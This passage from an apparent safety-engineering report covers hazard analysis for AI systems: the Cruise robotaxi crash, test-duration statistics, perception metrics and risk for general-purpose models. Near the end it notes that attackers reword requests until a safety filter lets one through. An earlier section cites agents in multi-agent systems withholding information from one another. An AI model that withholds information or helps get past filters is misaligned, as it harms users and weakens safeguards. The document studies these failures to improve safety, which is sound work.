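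STPA can also find errors that developers make before a component exists. In the sepsis project, the team preparing the data might include variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them could score well in tests but give no early warning, because it would rely on information that appears only after a doctor suspects sepsis. In all three projects, Rismani and colleagues found scenarios in which teams lacked feedback from one another, for example when developers trained a model on data that another group had collected earlier for its own purposes.

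Even so, the most common unsafe actions Rismani and colleagues found were ordinary malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. An FMEA would probably find many of these too. They did not have a second team analyse the same systems by another method, so their study shows that STPA works for AI systems but not how many more hazards it finds than other methods.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

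On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and published the firm's partly redacted analysis (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

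The taxi and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds later at 30 km/h.

Exponent does not sort the taxi's functions into those that erred and those that worked as designed, but its findings support this division:

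| Function | What it perceived or did | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Followed the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided, then repeatedly lost the pedestrian | Erred after the first collision |
| Planning | Checked whether either would enter the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other | Apparently as designed |
| Emergency reaction | Steered and braked for an unidentified object 0.25 seconds before impact | As designed, but too late |
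| Collision detection | Detected the impact but located it on the taxi's side | Erred |
| Choice of response | Selected pulling over, the response to a side collision, instead of an emergency stop | As designed, from wrong information |
| Map | Contained a wrong label for the edge of the lane | Erred |
| Wheel monitoring | Detected abnormal wheel rotation and stopped the taxi | As designed, without detecting the person |

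The collision detector used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where it had occurred. By then the pedestrian was so close to the taxi that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the taxi, although she was in front of it.

After a side collision, the taxi's software was supposed to move it to the outermost lane. The taxi was already there, but the software did not accept its position as a place to stop because of the wrong label on the map. The taxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the pedestrian underneath. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If either the impact location or the map label had been correct, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

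An FMEA of the taxi could have included a lost track, a wrong impact location and a mislabelled lane, though each looks fairly harmless by itself. The taxi braked even for objects it could not identify, and a map error would usually cause only an unnecessary change of position. The pull-over manoeuvre would not have been on a list of failures, because it worked as designed. It was meant to make the taxi safer by getting it out of traffic.

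A list of failures would also have left out the task of anticipating collisions between other road users, which Cruise had not assigned to any component. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its predictions of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with a collision between the two, but the planner used those predictions only to keep the taxi clear of both.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) calls such gaps functional insufficiencies, to distinguish them from narrower defects in how developers implemented a function. It also points out that the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct and would have passed a test of the model's accuracy, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

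Exponent and Koopman emphasize different findings about whether the taxi could have avoided first hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman stresses another of Exponent's results, that the taxi would have missed her if it had begun to brake as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. This difference matters for her initial injuries but not for the dragging, since Exponent agrees that an attentive driver would not have driven on after the impact without investigating.

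*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) identifies a simple rule that would have prevented the dragging despite the taxi's errors in tracking, impact location and mapping. Under this rule, a taxi that hits a pedestrian must not move until a remote operator confirms that it may. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already moving.

STPA could have led to the same rule. The unsafe control action is moving off when someone may be under the vehicle, and the loss scenario is that the software has the wrong location for that person. But this is easy to see in hindsight, and an engineer who had thought of the scenario beforehand could also have put it in a fault tree, with an AND gate joining the wrong impact location and the wrong map label. The crash therefore supports the need to look for combinations more strongly than it supports the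 claim that only STPA can find them.

#### Loosening the connections

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or expected (interactive complexity) and where a change in one part quickly affects others (tight coupling). The Cruise taxi was tightly coupled, because a single error about the location of the impact set it moving before anyone could step in.

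Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find Perrow too pessimistic because he considers only one remedy, redundancy. They agree with him that extra safety devices add complexity and can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

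But designers can also simplify a system or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Waiting for a remote operator would have given Cruise time to correct mistakes too, although a taxi that waits after every collision may block traffic or stand where another car could hit it.

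### When a better component makes the system worse

Developers often update the components of an AI system, and each update can create new interactions. Rismani and colleagues note that a change in one part of a system can lead to failures in another.

Suppose a shuttle's camera detector gives each possible pedestrian a score from 0 to 1, and the planner slows down if the score is at least 0.8. A new detector might do better than the old one in a test of how well its scores separate people from shadows, but give most real people scores of around 0.7. The planner would then no longer slow down for most pedestrians, even though nobody had changed the planner.

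An update to the planner can in turn change how often the detectors miss someone. If a new planner steers the shuttle closer to the kerb, twice as many pedestrians might step into its path. The shuttle would then fail to brake for someone twice as often, even if each detector still missed the same share of people.

Researchers observed such effects before language models became common. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captions photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, a second used them to write possible captions, and a third chose the best caption. The researchers had people correct the output of one component, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Correcting the word list sometimes produced a worse caption, because the later components handled the better list badly.

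Retraining the later components on the new input does not always solve this problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found cases in which improving one model made the whole system less accurate even after they had retrained the models that used its output. The effect also appeared in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. It can arise when the first model's score does not measure what the next model needs. For example, a model that estimates distances could improve its average score by doing better on roads and buildings while blurring the outlines of people.

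#### A more sensitive camera on the shuttle

When the dependence between its two detectors is included, the original shuttle causes serious harm at a rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, mostly because both detectors miss the same pedestrian. The engineers therefore make the camera detector more sensitive. It now misses 500 pedestrians in a million instead of 1,000, but it makes the shuttle brake needlessly twice as often.

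The lidar detector used to miss 5% of the people whom the camera missed. If the engineers assume that this share stays the same, they will expect the pedestrian hazard to halve. But suppose that the lidar had already detected all 500 of the people whom the camera newly detects. The two detectors then still miss the same 50 people in a million:

| Hazard | Rate before the change | Rate the engineers expect | Actual rate after the change |
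|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The shuttle enters too small a gap in traffic | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The shuttle brakes hard for no reason | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A door closes on a passenger | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total per hour | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The camera now misses half as many people as before, but the shuttle has become more dangerous. The lidar has not changed, yet it now misses 10% of the people whom the camera misses (50 of 500). This conditional miss rate depends on the camera as well as the lidar, so a lidar supplier that had promised to keep it below 5% would have failed to do so because of someone else's update to the camera.

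The change would have been worthwhile if the lidar had missed more than 4 of the 500 newly detected people. Each pedestrian per million whom both detectors miss adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the hourly rate, so removing four such misses would offset the extra needless braking. The engineers could have checked this beforehand by running the new camera detector on recordings of people whom the old camera detector and the lidar had both missed.

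Checking the camera detector against its own targets would have given some warning, because it now causes 2 × 10⁻³ needless brakings an hour, well above its target of 1.1 × 10⁻³. A team that checked only for missed pedestrians, the larger hazard, would not have noticed the excess.

### Errors that spread between AI agents

Some developers divide a task among several AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work in steps. Each agent takes the output of others as its input. If ten agents work in sequence and each introduces an error in 1% of tasks that no later agent corrects, the final result contains an error in about 10% of tasks.

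How far errors spread depends on how the developer arranges the agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), researchers introduced errors into the work of some agents. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent supervised two others that also communicated with each other. In two other arrangements, it fell by 10.5% and 23.7%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four arrangements of several agents, in 180 configurations. By the paper's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them. Multiplying one agent's failure rate by these factors doesn't give the system's failure rate, since a system can't fail 17 times as often as an agent that fails at 30% of its tasks. Central coordination improved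 results on a financial analysis task by 81% compared with a single agent, but on tasks that required step-by-step planning, every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure from records of such systems at work. These include withholding information that another agent needs and ignoring what another agent has said. Testing one agent alone could not reveal either failure. All three papers used models that developers have since replaced, so newer agents may catch more of each other's errors. The percentages may change, but the way agents are arranged will probably still matter, because even a very accurate agent can act only on the information it receives.

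### Whether interaction hazards can have probabilities

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson objects to treating interaction hazards like component failures. Engineers usually model component failures as random, but she argues that the design errors behind interaction accidents are not. No database contains a failure rate for the mismatch between the lander's legs and its software. Once engineers know about such an error, they can remove it instead of estimating how often it will cause a crash.

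She also doubts that analysts can show a system to be safe once its design is complete. According to *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blog post about one of her talks, she said that hazard analysis can help people find problems but cannot prove that none exist. She warned against using it to seek confirmation that a system is safe. STPA fits this view because it produces a list of requirements rather than a probability.

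The usual reply is that a numerical limit still needs an estimate, and leaving a hazard out of the total amounts to estimating its rate at zero. As with a software fault, engineers can base the estimate on how often the triggering situation arises. Suppose that the second shuttle stops away from a bus stop once an hour, a passenger presses the door button on 1 of 1,000 such occasions, and stepping out causes serious harm 1 time in 2,000:

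1 × 0.001 × 0.0005 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This would use up half of a limit of 10⁻⁶. The product contains no failure probability, because the doors open every time, as designed.

Engineers may also need rates of harm to choose a remedy. Leveson herself gives the example of conflicting requirements for train doors, which must stay closed unless the train is at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Locking the second shuttle's doors between stops would protect passengers from traffic but could trap them in a fire. An emergency handle would let them out, but some passengers would use it just to get off early. To choose between these designs, the engineers have to estimate at least roughly how often each would lead to harm.

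Leveson accepts accident rates for some purposes. She, Dulac and their colleagues write that the proper way to compare the safety of organisations is by their accident rates for a given activity over the same operating time. Her objection applies more strongly to predictions made before any such record exists. Even a long record can mislead about an interaction that has not yet occurred. For example, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before the San Francisco crash.

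The reply is convincing for interactions that engineers have identified, where a rough rate is better than an implicit zero. But Leveson is right that an analysis of the design cannot supply a number for interactions that nobody has thought of. Engineers can use STPA to make their list more complete, remove the hazards they can, estimate the rest and keep the total well below the limit. They cannot determine from the analysis how far below the limit the total has to be.

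For many AI systems, even the known hazards are hard to quantify, because nobody has measured how a component's behaviour relates to harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures, taken from 257 papers, of whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. It found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a component-level measurement to harm that users experienced. Most measures assessed a model or its output, and only 27% had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

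The review excluded robots and vehicles, and its database search ended with papers from August 2023, so it provides little information about shuttles. For a vehicle, engineers can use physics and crash records to estimate how failing to detect a pedestrian leads to an injury. It is much harder to estimate how errors lead to harm for a system such as a chatbot. For example, one measure in the review is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, and a developer could halve that share without knowing whether fewer people had been harmed.

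## Testing whether the limit is met

The fifth premise of the argument from component targets to the overall limit is that failure figures from testing hold in operation. Engineers could avoid the argument by running whole shuttles, counting the serious injuries and deaths, and comparing the rate with the limit. This would require no list of hazards, formula or assumption about dependence between failures, but it would take a great many hours of operation.

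### How long the shuttle must run without harm

Suppose that a shuttle causes serious harm at a constant rate r, and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it causes no serious harm in T hours is then e^(−rT). The engineers want a test that a shuttle over the limit, L, would rarely pass. They therefore choose T so that a shuttle exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

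e^(−LT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) ÷ L ≈ 3 ÷ L

For the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, this gives 3 million hours without a serious injury or death. A fleet of 250 shuttles that together run a million hours a year would need three years. 99% confidence would require 4.6 million hours, and 63% confidence would require 1 million. ISO 21448 contains the same formula but prescribes no confidence level, and according to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses a confidence level of only about two-thirds.

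A shuttle that meets the limit can still fail this test. At the rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that the engineers first calculated, a shuttle would cause an average of 2.25 serious injuries or deaths in 3 million hours and have only about a 1 in 10 chance of causing none. A shuttle at 10⁻⁷ per hour would pass about three times in four. The engineers can make a shuttle that meets the limit more likely to pass by allowing some injuries or deaths and running the test for longer. With one allowed, the test takes 4.7 million hours. They would need about 90 million hours to give the shuttle at 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour an 80% chance of passing.

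Testers have to choose the number of allowed events before they start. If they plan to allow none but see one after 2 million hours and extend the test, they give a dangerous shuttle a second chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues therefore treat the first event as a failed test, after which the developer may have to change the system and must restart the test.

Finding out that a shuttle is very dangerous takes much less time. A shuttle that exceeded the limit tenfold would cause its first serious injury or death after 100,000 hours on average. However, the victim would be a member of the public, so a developer needs other evidence before starting such a test.

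Passing at 95% confidence also doesn't mean the shuttle has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. If developers tested 100 designs, of which 90 were just over the limit and 10 caused harm at a rate of 10⁻⁷, about 4.5 of the bad designs and 7.4 of the good ones would pass. More than a third of the designs that passed would therefore be over the limit.

### What component tests save

The same rule applies to encounters. To show that a detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. The looser target of 2 in 1,000 requires about 1,500. Both numbers are small compared with 3 million hours. The engineers can also test both detectors on the same pedestrians.

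But these tests do not show how often both detectors miss the same person. If the other three hazards cause harm at their estimated total of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 3 × 10⁻⁷ remains for the pedestrian hazard. Let q be the probability that both detectors miss a pedestrian:

0.1 × q × 0.5 = 3 × 10⁻⁷, so q = 6 × 10⁻⁶

The shuttle may therefore miss at most 6 pedestrians per million, and showing this takes about 500,000 encounters without a joint miss. If the engineers could assume that the detectors' misses are independent, they would only have to show that each detector misses fewer than about 2.4 pedestrians in 1,000, which takes roughly 1,200 encounters. The test would be about 400 times shorter, but the earlier examples showed why the engineers can't assume independence without evidence.

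| What the engineers count | Rate they have to show | Test length without an event, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm from any cause | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million hours |
| Serious harm from small gaps in traffic | 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | 7.5 million hours |
| Serious harm from the doors | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours |
| Needless hard braking | 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours |
| Pedestrians missed by one detector | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters |
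| Pedestrians missed by both detectors | 6 in 1 million | 500,000 encounters |

Dividing the limit makes some tests longer. The doors have only a tenth of the limit, so counting injuries from them alone takes ten times as many hours as counting injuries from every cause. The engineers save time only if they can count something more frequent than harm. For example, they count needless brakings and assume that 2 in 10,000 cause serious harm. If the true share were 10 in 10,000, a shuttle would still pass the test even though needless braking was seriously hurting passengers five times as often as the engineers thought.

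In ordinary service, even the joint-miss test takes longer than the test of the whole shuttle, because at 0.1 encounters an hour, 500,000 encounters take 5 million hours. In a busy town centre with ten encounters an hour, they take only 50,000 hours, but the pedestrians there may be easier or harder to detect than those on the shuttle's usual route.

### Ways to shorten road tests

In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing. They start from an example in ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking, where the hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason. The benchmark is the average distance human drivers travel between rear-end collisions, calculated by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions. If drivers had one such collision per million kilometres, the car would have to travel 3 million kilometres without braking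 needlessly to show at 95% confidence that it does so less often than once per million kilometres.

This benchmark is strict in one respect, because most needless brakings cause no collision. But the braking system could still pass while causing more collisions than it prevents, because it cannot prevent all the collisions that humans cause.

Betschinske and colleagues validate each hazardous behaviour separately in their model because each needs its own benchmark and acceptable rate. Rear-end collisions are a sensible benchmark for needless braking but not for failing to detect a pedestrian. One test drive can still supply data on both behaviours.

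The review covers ten ways to reduce the effort:

| Approach | How it could shorten the test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Convert acceptable harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour | The behaviour is more frequent than the harm | The conversion may leave out dependencies |
| Count precursors of the hazardous behaviour | Precursors are more frequent still | The share that leads to the behaviour may change with the system |
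| Test redundant channels separately | Each channel can have a looser target | The channels may fail together |
| Lower the required confidence | Fewer hours are necessary | The evidence becomes weaker |
| Test sequentially | Engineers can evaluate the data as they arrive | A test without events rarely becomes shorter |
| Use Bayesian statistics | Earlier knowledge can count as evidence | No standard method determines how much it should count |
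| Choose demanding routes | Rare events happen more often | Nobody has shown how to convert the results to ordinary routes |
| Extrapolate from near misses | Near misses are more frequent than collisions | The result depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Replay recorded drives | Old recordings can test new software | New sensors would have recorded different data |
| Test selected scenarios | Engineers can stage or simulate rare situations | No accepted threshold says when they have tested enough |

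Counting precursors works well if a system often comes close to an error. For example, an emergency braking system might falsely predict many collisions but brake for only a few of them. Engineers can estimate the rate of false predictions from a fairly short drive and multiply it by the share that leads to braking. To estimate that share, they can run the new software on recordings from an older car, but they have to show that both cars produce the same kinds of false prediction.

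Near misses can also shorten testing. Several studies in the review fitted a statistical curve to the most dangerous moments in ordinary driving and extended it to estimate how often cars collide. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required far less driving than a zero-event test, but they varied considerably depending on how danger was measured.

The purely statistical options help less than they seem to. A sequential test lets engineers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and they don't have to start again after each event. But to improve on the zero-event test at 99% confidence, they would have to accept at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that has the better rate the test is designed to recognise.

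In Bayesian statistics, engineers start with a distribution describing their beliefs about the harm rate and update it with the test results. If they treat every rate as equally plausible at the start, the shuttle again needs 3 million hours of testing. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces this to 1.9 million hours without any new evidence about the shuttle. Betschinske and colleagues recommend starting with equally plausible rates until researchers agree on how to include earlier knowledge.

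They conclude that none of the ten alternatives can fully replace road testing. Scenario tests are the most widely favoured, but engineers need driving data to find the scenarios, estimate how often they occur and check that none are missing. Simulators reproduce sensors and surroundings imperfectly, and a test track is much simpler than a street. A vehicle may also pass a test at two similar speeds and fail it at a speed in between.

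The reviewers acknowledge that the ratings behind this conclusion are their own judgement. But the automotive supplier Continental funded the work, and a supplier would benefit from shorter tests, so the funder had no obvious reason to want this negative finding.

Road testing is still not sufficient on its own. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much test driving for systems that let the driver look away as for systems that the driver supervises. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual calculation gives a distance too long to be feasible for the more automated systems. The suggested amount is therefore a practical compromise, and the developer needs other evidence to make up the difference.

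### From detector errors to crashes

Much of that other evidence comes from tests of perception, whose usual scores are a poor measure of harm. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a score that accounts for detection time and sorts results into five grades, from insufficient to excellent. An excellent grade does not guarantee a safe vehicle, because the score covers only perception. To compare a detector with a limit on harm, engineers have to work out which errors lead to a crash and how often.

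#### Counting only the errors that matter

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) do this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle in a city. They tested a lidar detector on recordings made in Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They counted only the frames in which the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead, and ignored any missed cars parked at the side of the road.

One missed frame is harmless, because the car's software keeps tracking the other vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Salay and colleagues used simulation and simple physics to find that the car must then stop braking for at least another 0.48 seconds to cause a crash. That is five more misses at ten frames a second, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

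An approach from the speed limit of 40 km/h lasts at most 55 frames. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames, with an upper estimate of 6.7% at 99% confidence. If misses in different frames are independent, the upper estimate gives a probability of about 1 in 87,000 of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. For crowded scenes, the upper estimate is 11%, which gives about 1 in 490. Weighting these probabilities by how often each kind of scene occurs gives at most about 1 dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches.

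Crowded scenes contribute 89% of that figure, although the detector actually missed a slightly smaller share of vehicles in them (4.5%). The upper estimate is high because the recordings contained only 67 suitable crowded frames. More test data from crowded streets might lower the bound substantially without any change to the detector.

The final bound is a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second, which comes to about 0.008 per hour, or one crash every 126 hours. The true rate should be much lower if the assumptions hold, since Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every junction and a crash after any 14 misses. But the bound is far too high to show that a limit like the shuttle's is met.

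Assuming that frames are independent makes the figure too low. Salay and colleagues concede that the assumption does not hold for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were missed in this way, at least 1 in 1,000 approaches would include a dangerous sequence, ten times the calculated bound.

#### Computing the behaviour of the whole system

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) starts from a detector's confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each possible report for each kind of object. In one example, the detector reports a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as another object twice, and as empty pavement 3 times.

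A simulated car has to stop just before a pedestrian on the pavement. At each step it receives a new report, then slows down for a pedestrian or an object, or speeds up for an empty pavement. The error table gives the probability of each change of speed. A program goes through every possible sequence of these changes and adds up the probabilities of those in which the car stops at the right place.

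At top speed, the car stops in time only if the detector reports a pedestrian or an object in nine steps and a pedestrian in the tenth:

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints 0.895, but the formula gives 0.0895, so a detector that is right two-thirds of the time lets the car stop on only 9% of approaches. The car is more likely to stop at low speeds because it gets more chances to correct an error. The calculation also shows that a detector that reports pedestrians too readily makes the car stop more often when nobody is there.

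Unlike a detector's average accuracy, this method accounts for how the planner responds to errors. But its error table contains averages, and the calculation treats successive errors as independent. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in any one frame, and the car needs to detect each pedestrian at least once in ten frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a given pedestrian in all ten frames is 1 in 10 billion. If the detector always misses the same 10% of people, the error table is the same, but the car fails to see 1 person in 10.

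*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) presents a later version of the method that uses separate tables for different distances. It also scores the detector on what the planner needs to know. A car should stop for a group of five people at a crossing whether the detector finds one of them or all five, so missing four does not count as an error. These changes made the calculation less pessimistic. It still assumes that the surroundings do not change and that the car knows where each object is, so it does not yet cover a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road.

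### Choosing representative tests

All these calculations depend on the test data having the same mix of situations as real operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but in Germany, where he puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the program would be right 90.7% of the time.

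Suppose again that 2% of the pedestrians who step out in front of the shuttle do so in heavy rain, and that each detector misses 5% of these people and nobody else. Each detector's true miss rate is then 1 in 1,000. A test with no rain would give a miss rate of zero, and a test with 20% of encounters in heavy rain would give 1 in 100, ten times the true rate.

Wiesbrock proposes drawing tests from a probabilistic model of the operating environment. Engineers first list what the system can encounter and the properties that matter, such as weather, track layout and obstacles for a driverless train. They then enter how often each property occurs and how one affects another, for example that snow is more likely in winter. Software calculates the probability of each combination and selects test cases in proportion to these probabilities. Engineers can also use the model to reweight old results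 and calculate when they have tested enough.

Such a model makes the assumptions behind a test visible, so an authority can question the share of rainy hours instead of trusting the test set as a whole. But the model does not correct a wrong share, and it leaves out umbrellas if nobody has listed them. Engineers also have the least data on the rare combinations that cause most of the harm.

Engineers who know how often each condition occurs in real use can also test difficult conditions more often and correct for this afterwards. If 2% of pedestrians step out in heavy rain and all joint misses happen there, a limit of 6 joint misses per million pedestrians would allow 3 per 10,000 pedestrians in the rain. Showing that the detectors meet this limit would take about 10,000 rainy encounters instead of 500,000 ordinary ones. But the engineers would need separate evidence that the detectors never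 miss the same person in dry weather, because a few undetected joint misses among the other 98% of pedestrians could be enough to reach the overall limit.

### What a fleet's record can settle

Once vehicles are in service, their record is evidence about the whole system in real traffic. Cruise's cars drove five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before the San Francisco crash. By the zero-event rule, this gives 95% confidence that the rate was below one injured pedestrian per 1.7 million miles. The crash is consistent with that bound, because the record was too short to rule out a rate of one such crash every several million miles.

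How much a record can settle depends on the severity of the harm. Take an invented robotaxi fleet that has driven 10 million hours and causes harm at about half the rate of human drivers:

| Harm | Invented human rate per hour | Events in the fleet's record | Highest rate the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence | Better than human drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Shown |
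| Serious injury or death | 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ | Narrowly not shown |
| Death | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Not shown |

The operator can show that its cars injure fewer people, and will probably soon be able to show the same for serious injuries. Deaths are too rare for this. Even without any deaths, the fleet would have to drive 30 million hours to show a death rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the European Commission's indicative figure. If the true rate were half that figure, the fleet would need to drive about 200 million hours to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate was below it.

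It is plausible that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths if the same kinds of crash cause both. But a driverless car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault at high speed, so an operator who infers fewer deaths from fewer injuries also needs evidence about crash speeds and causes.

### Updates and changed conditions

A long operating record may not describe the system now on the road. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change to a system's software or structure can alter its behaviour considerably. If the shuttle's developer released new software every month, the fleet of 250 would run each version for about 83,000 hours. If no serious harm occurred in that time, the operator could conclude from the zero-event rule only that the rate was below 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a bound 36 times the limit. To test each version against the limit within its month, the operator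 would need 9,000 shuttles.

Adding up the hours of all versions gives a longer record but assumes that no update made the shuttle worse. If one version was dangerous, the combined record could still look safe because of two years of safe driving by the others. A developer can support the assumption by running each new version on old recordings, provided that the replay reproduces what the software would receive on the road. Replay works best for detectors, because a recording cannot show how a pedestrian would have reacted if a new planner had steered the shuttle differently.

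New hardware weakens the old evidence further, because a sensor with a different resolution or mounting position produces different data. Even a different vehicle's vibration can affect the measurements. In 2021 the supplier ZF announced a system to convert old recordings into the data new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details that would let them check it.

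Component evidence can be easier to update. In the method of Salay and colleagues, engineers have to measure new miss rates for a retrained detector, but they can keep the same list of hazards and test sets and recalculate the bound automatically. This saves a lot of work for components that developers retrain often, provided that the old test sets remain representative and the new detector doesn't change where or how the vehicle drives.

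An unchanged shuttle can exceed its limit when conditions change. Suppose that a shuttle exactly at its limit, with 6 joint misses per million pedestrians, moves to a town where people step into its path once an hour instead of once every ten hours. The pedestrian hazard rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the total rises to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers can calculate this before the move if they have separate figures for exposure and joint misses, but not if they have only a record of few injuries in the old town.

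Harm is too rare to show quickly that a change has made the shuttle less safe. If an update raised the shuttle's rate to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the fleet of 250 would take almost four months on average to cause the first serious injury or death. Needless braking, at 10⁻³ per hour, happens about 19 times a week across the fleet, so a doubling would be noticeable within a week or two. Joint misses are harder to monitor because the shuttle's own logs don't record them.

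## General-purpose AI without a fixed use

The shuttle has one job, and its engineers know roughly how often pedestrians step in front of it. Different customers may use a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, for tasks as varied as writing emails, answering medical questions and trying to break into computers. To apply an overall limit to the model, a developer would need a figure for the combined harm from all these uses.

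A learned component's failure probability depends on how often it receives the inputs it gets wrong. For a general-purpose model, nobody knows these frequencies, and they change with every new customer. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in response to 1 in 10,000 questions about medicines. This flaw harms nobody if a law firm uses the model only to summarise contracts, but if a pharmacy chain uses it to answer a million questions about medicines a day, it gives dangerous advice about 100 times a day.

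Deliberate misuse causes a further problem, because attackers choose their inputs. Suppose a filter stops all but 1 in 10,000 requests for help with a break-in. An attacker can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, then reuse and publish that version. The filter may then fail almost every time. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 attempts, so an analyst who treats every attempt as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

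### A separate assessment for each use

Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have so many possible applications that assessing their risk is intractable without a defined operational design domain. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and considers it unproductive to insist on first working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

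This makes an overall limit workable again. The pharmacy chain can count its questions and test the model on a representative sample of them. If 1 in 10,000 answers contains dangerous advice, and 1 in 1,000 of those leads to serious harm, the rate is one case per 10 million questions. The chain can compare this rate with a limit, add the risks from the service's other hazards, and decide what to fix.

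An assessment of intended uses leaves out people who use the model for something else. A model often can't tell when a user has left its intended domain, whereas a self-driving shuttle can detect snow and stop. For example, a request to find the weak points in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. No one adds up the separate assessments, either. If a thousand companies each ran a service built on the model that caused one serious injury a year, every service might be within its own limit while the model contributed to a thousand injuries a year.

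### Starting from selected harms

Other researchers start from a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, and trace how a model could contribute to it. They then need to know the exposure only for that scenario, for example how many criminal groups attack hospitals. Touzet and colleagues concede that foreseeing every path to harm from a general-purpose model is very difficult, and they recommend concentrating on the scenarios that contribute most to the risk.

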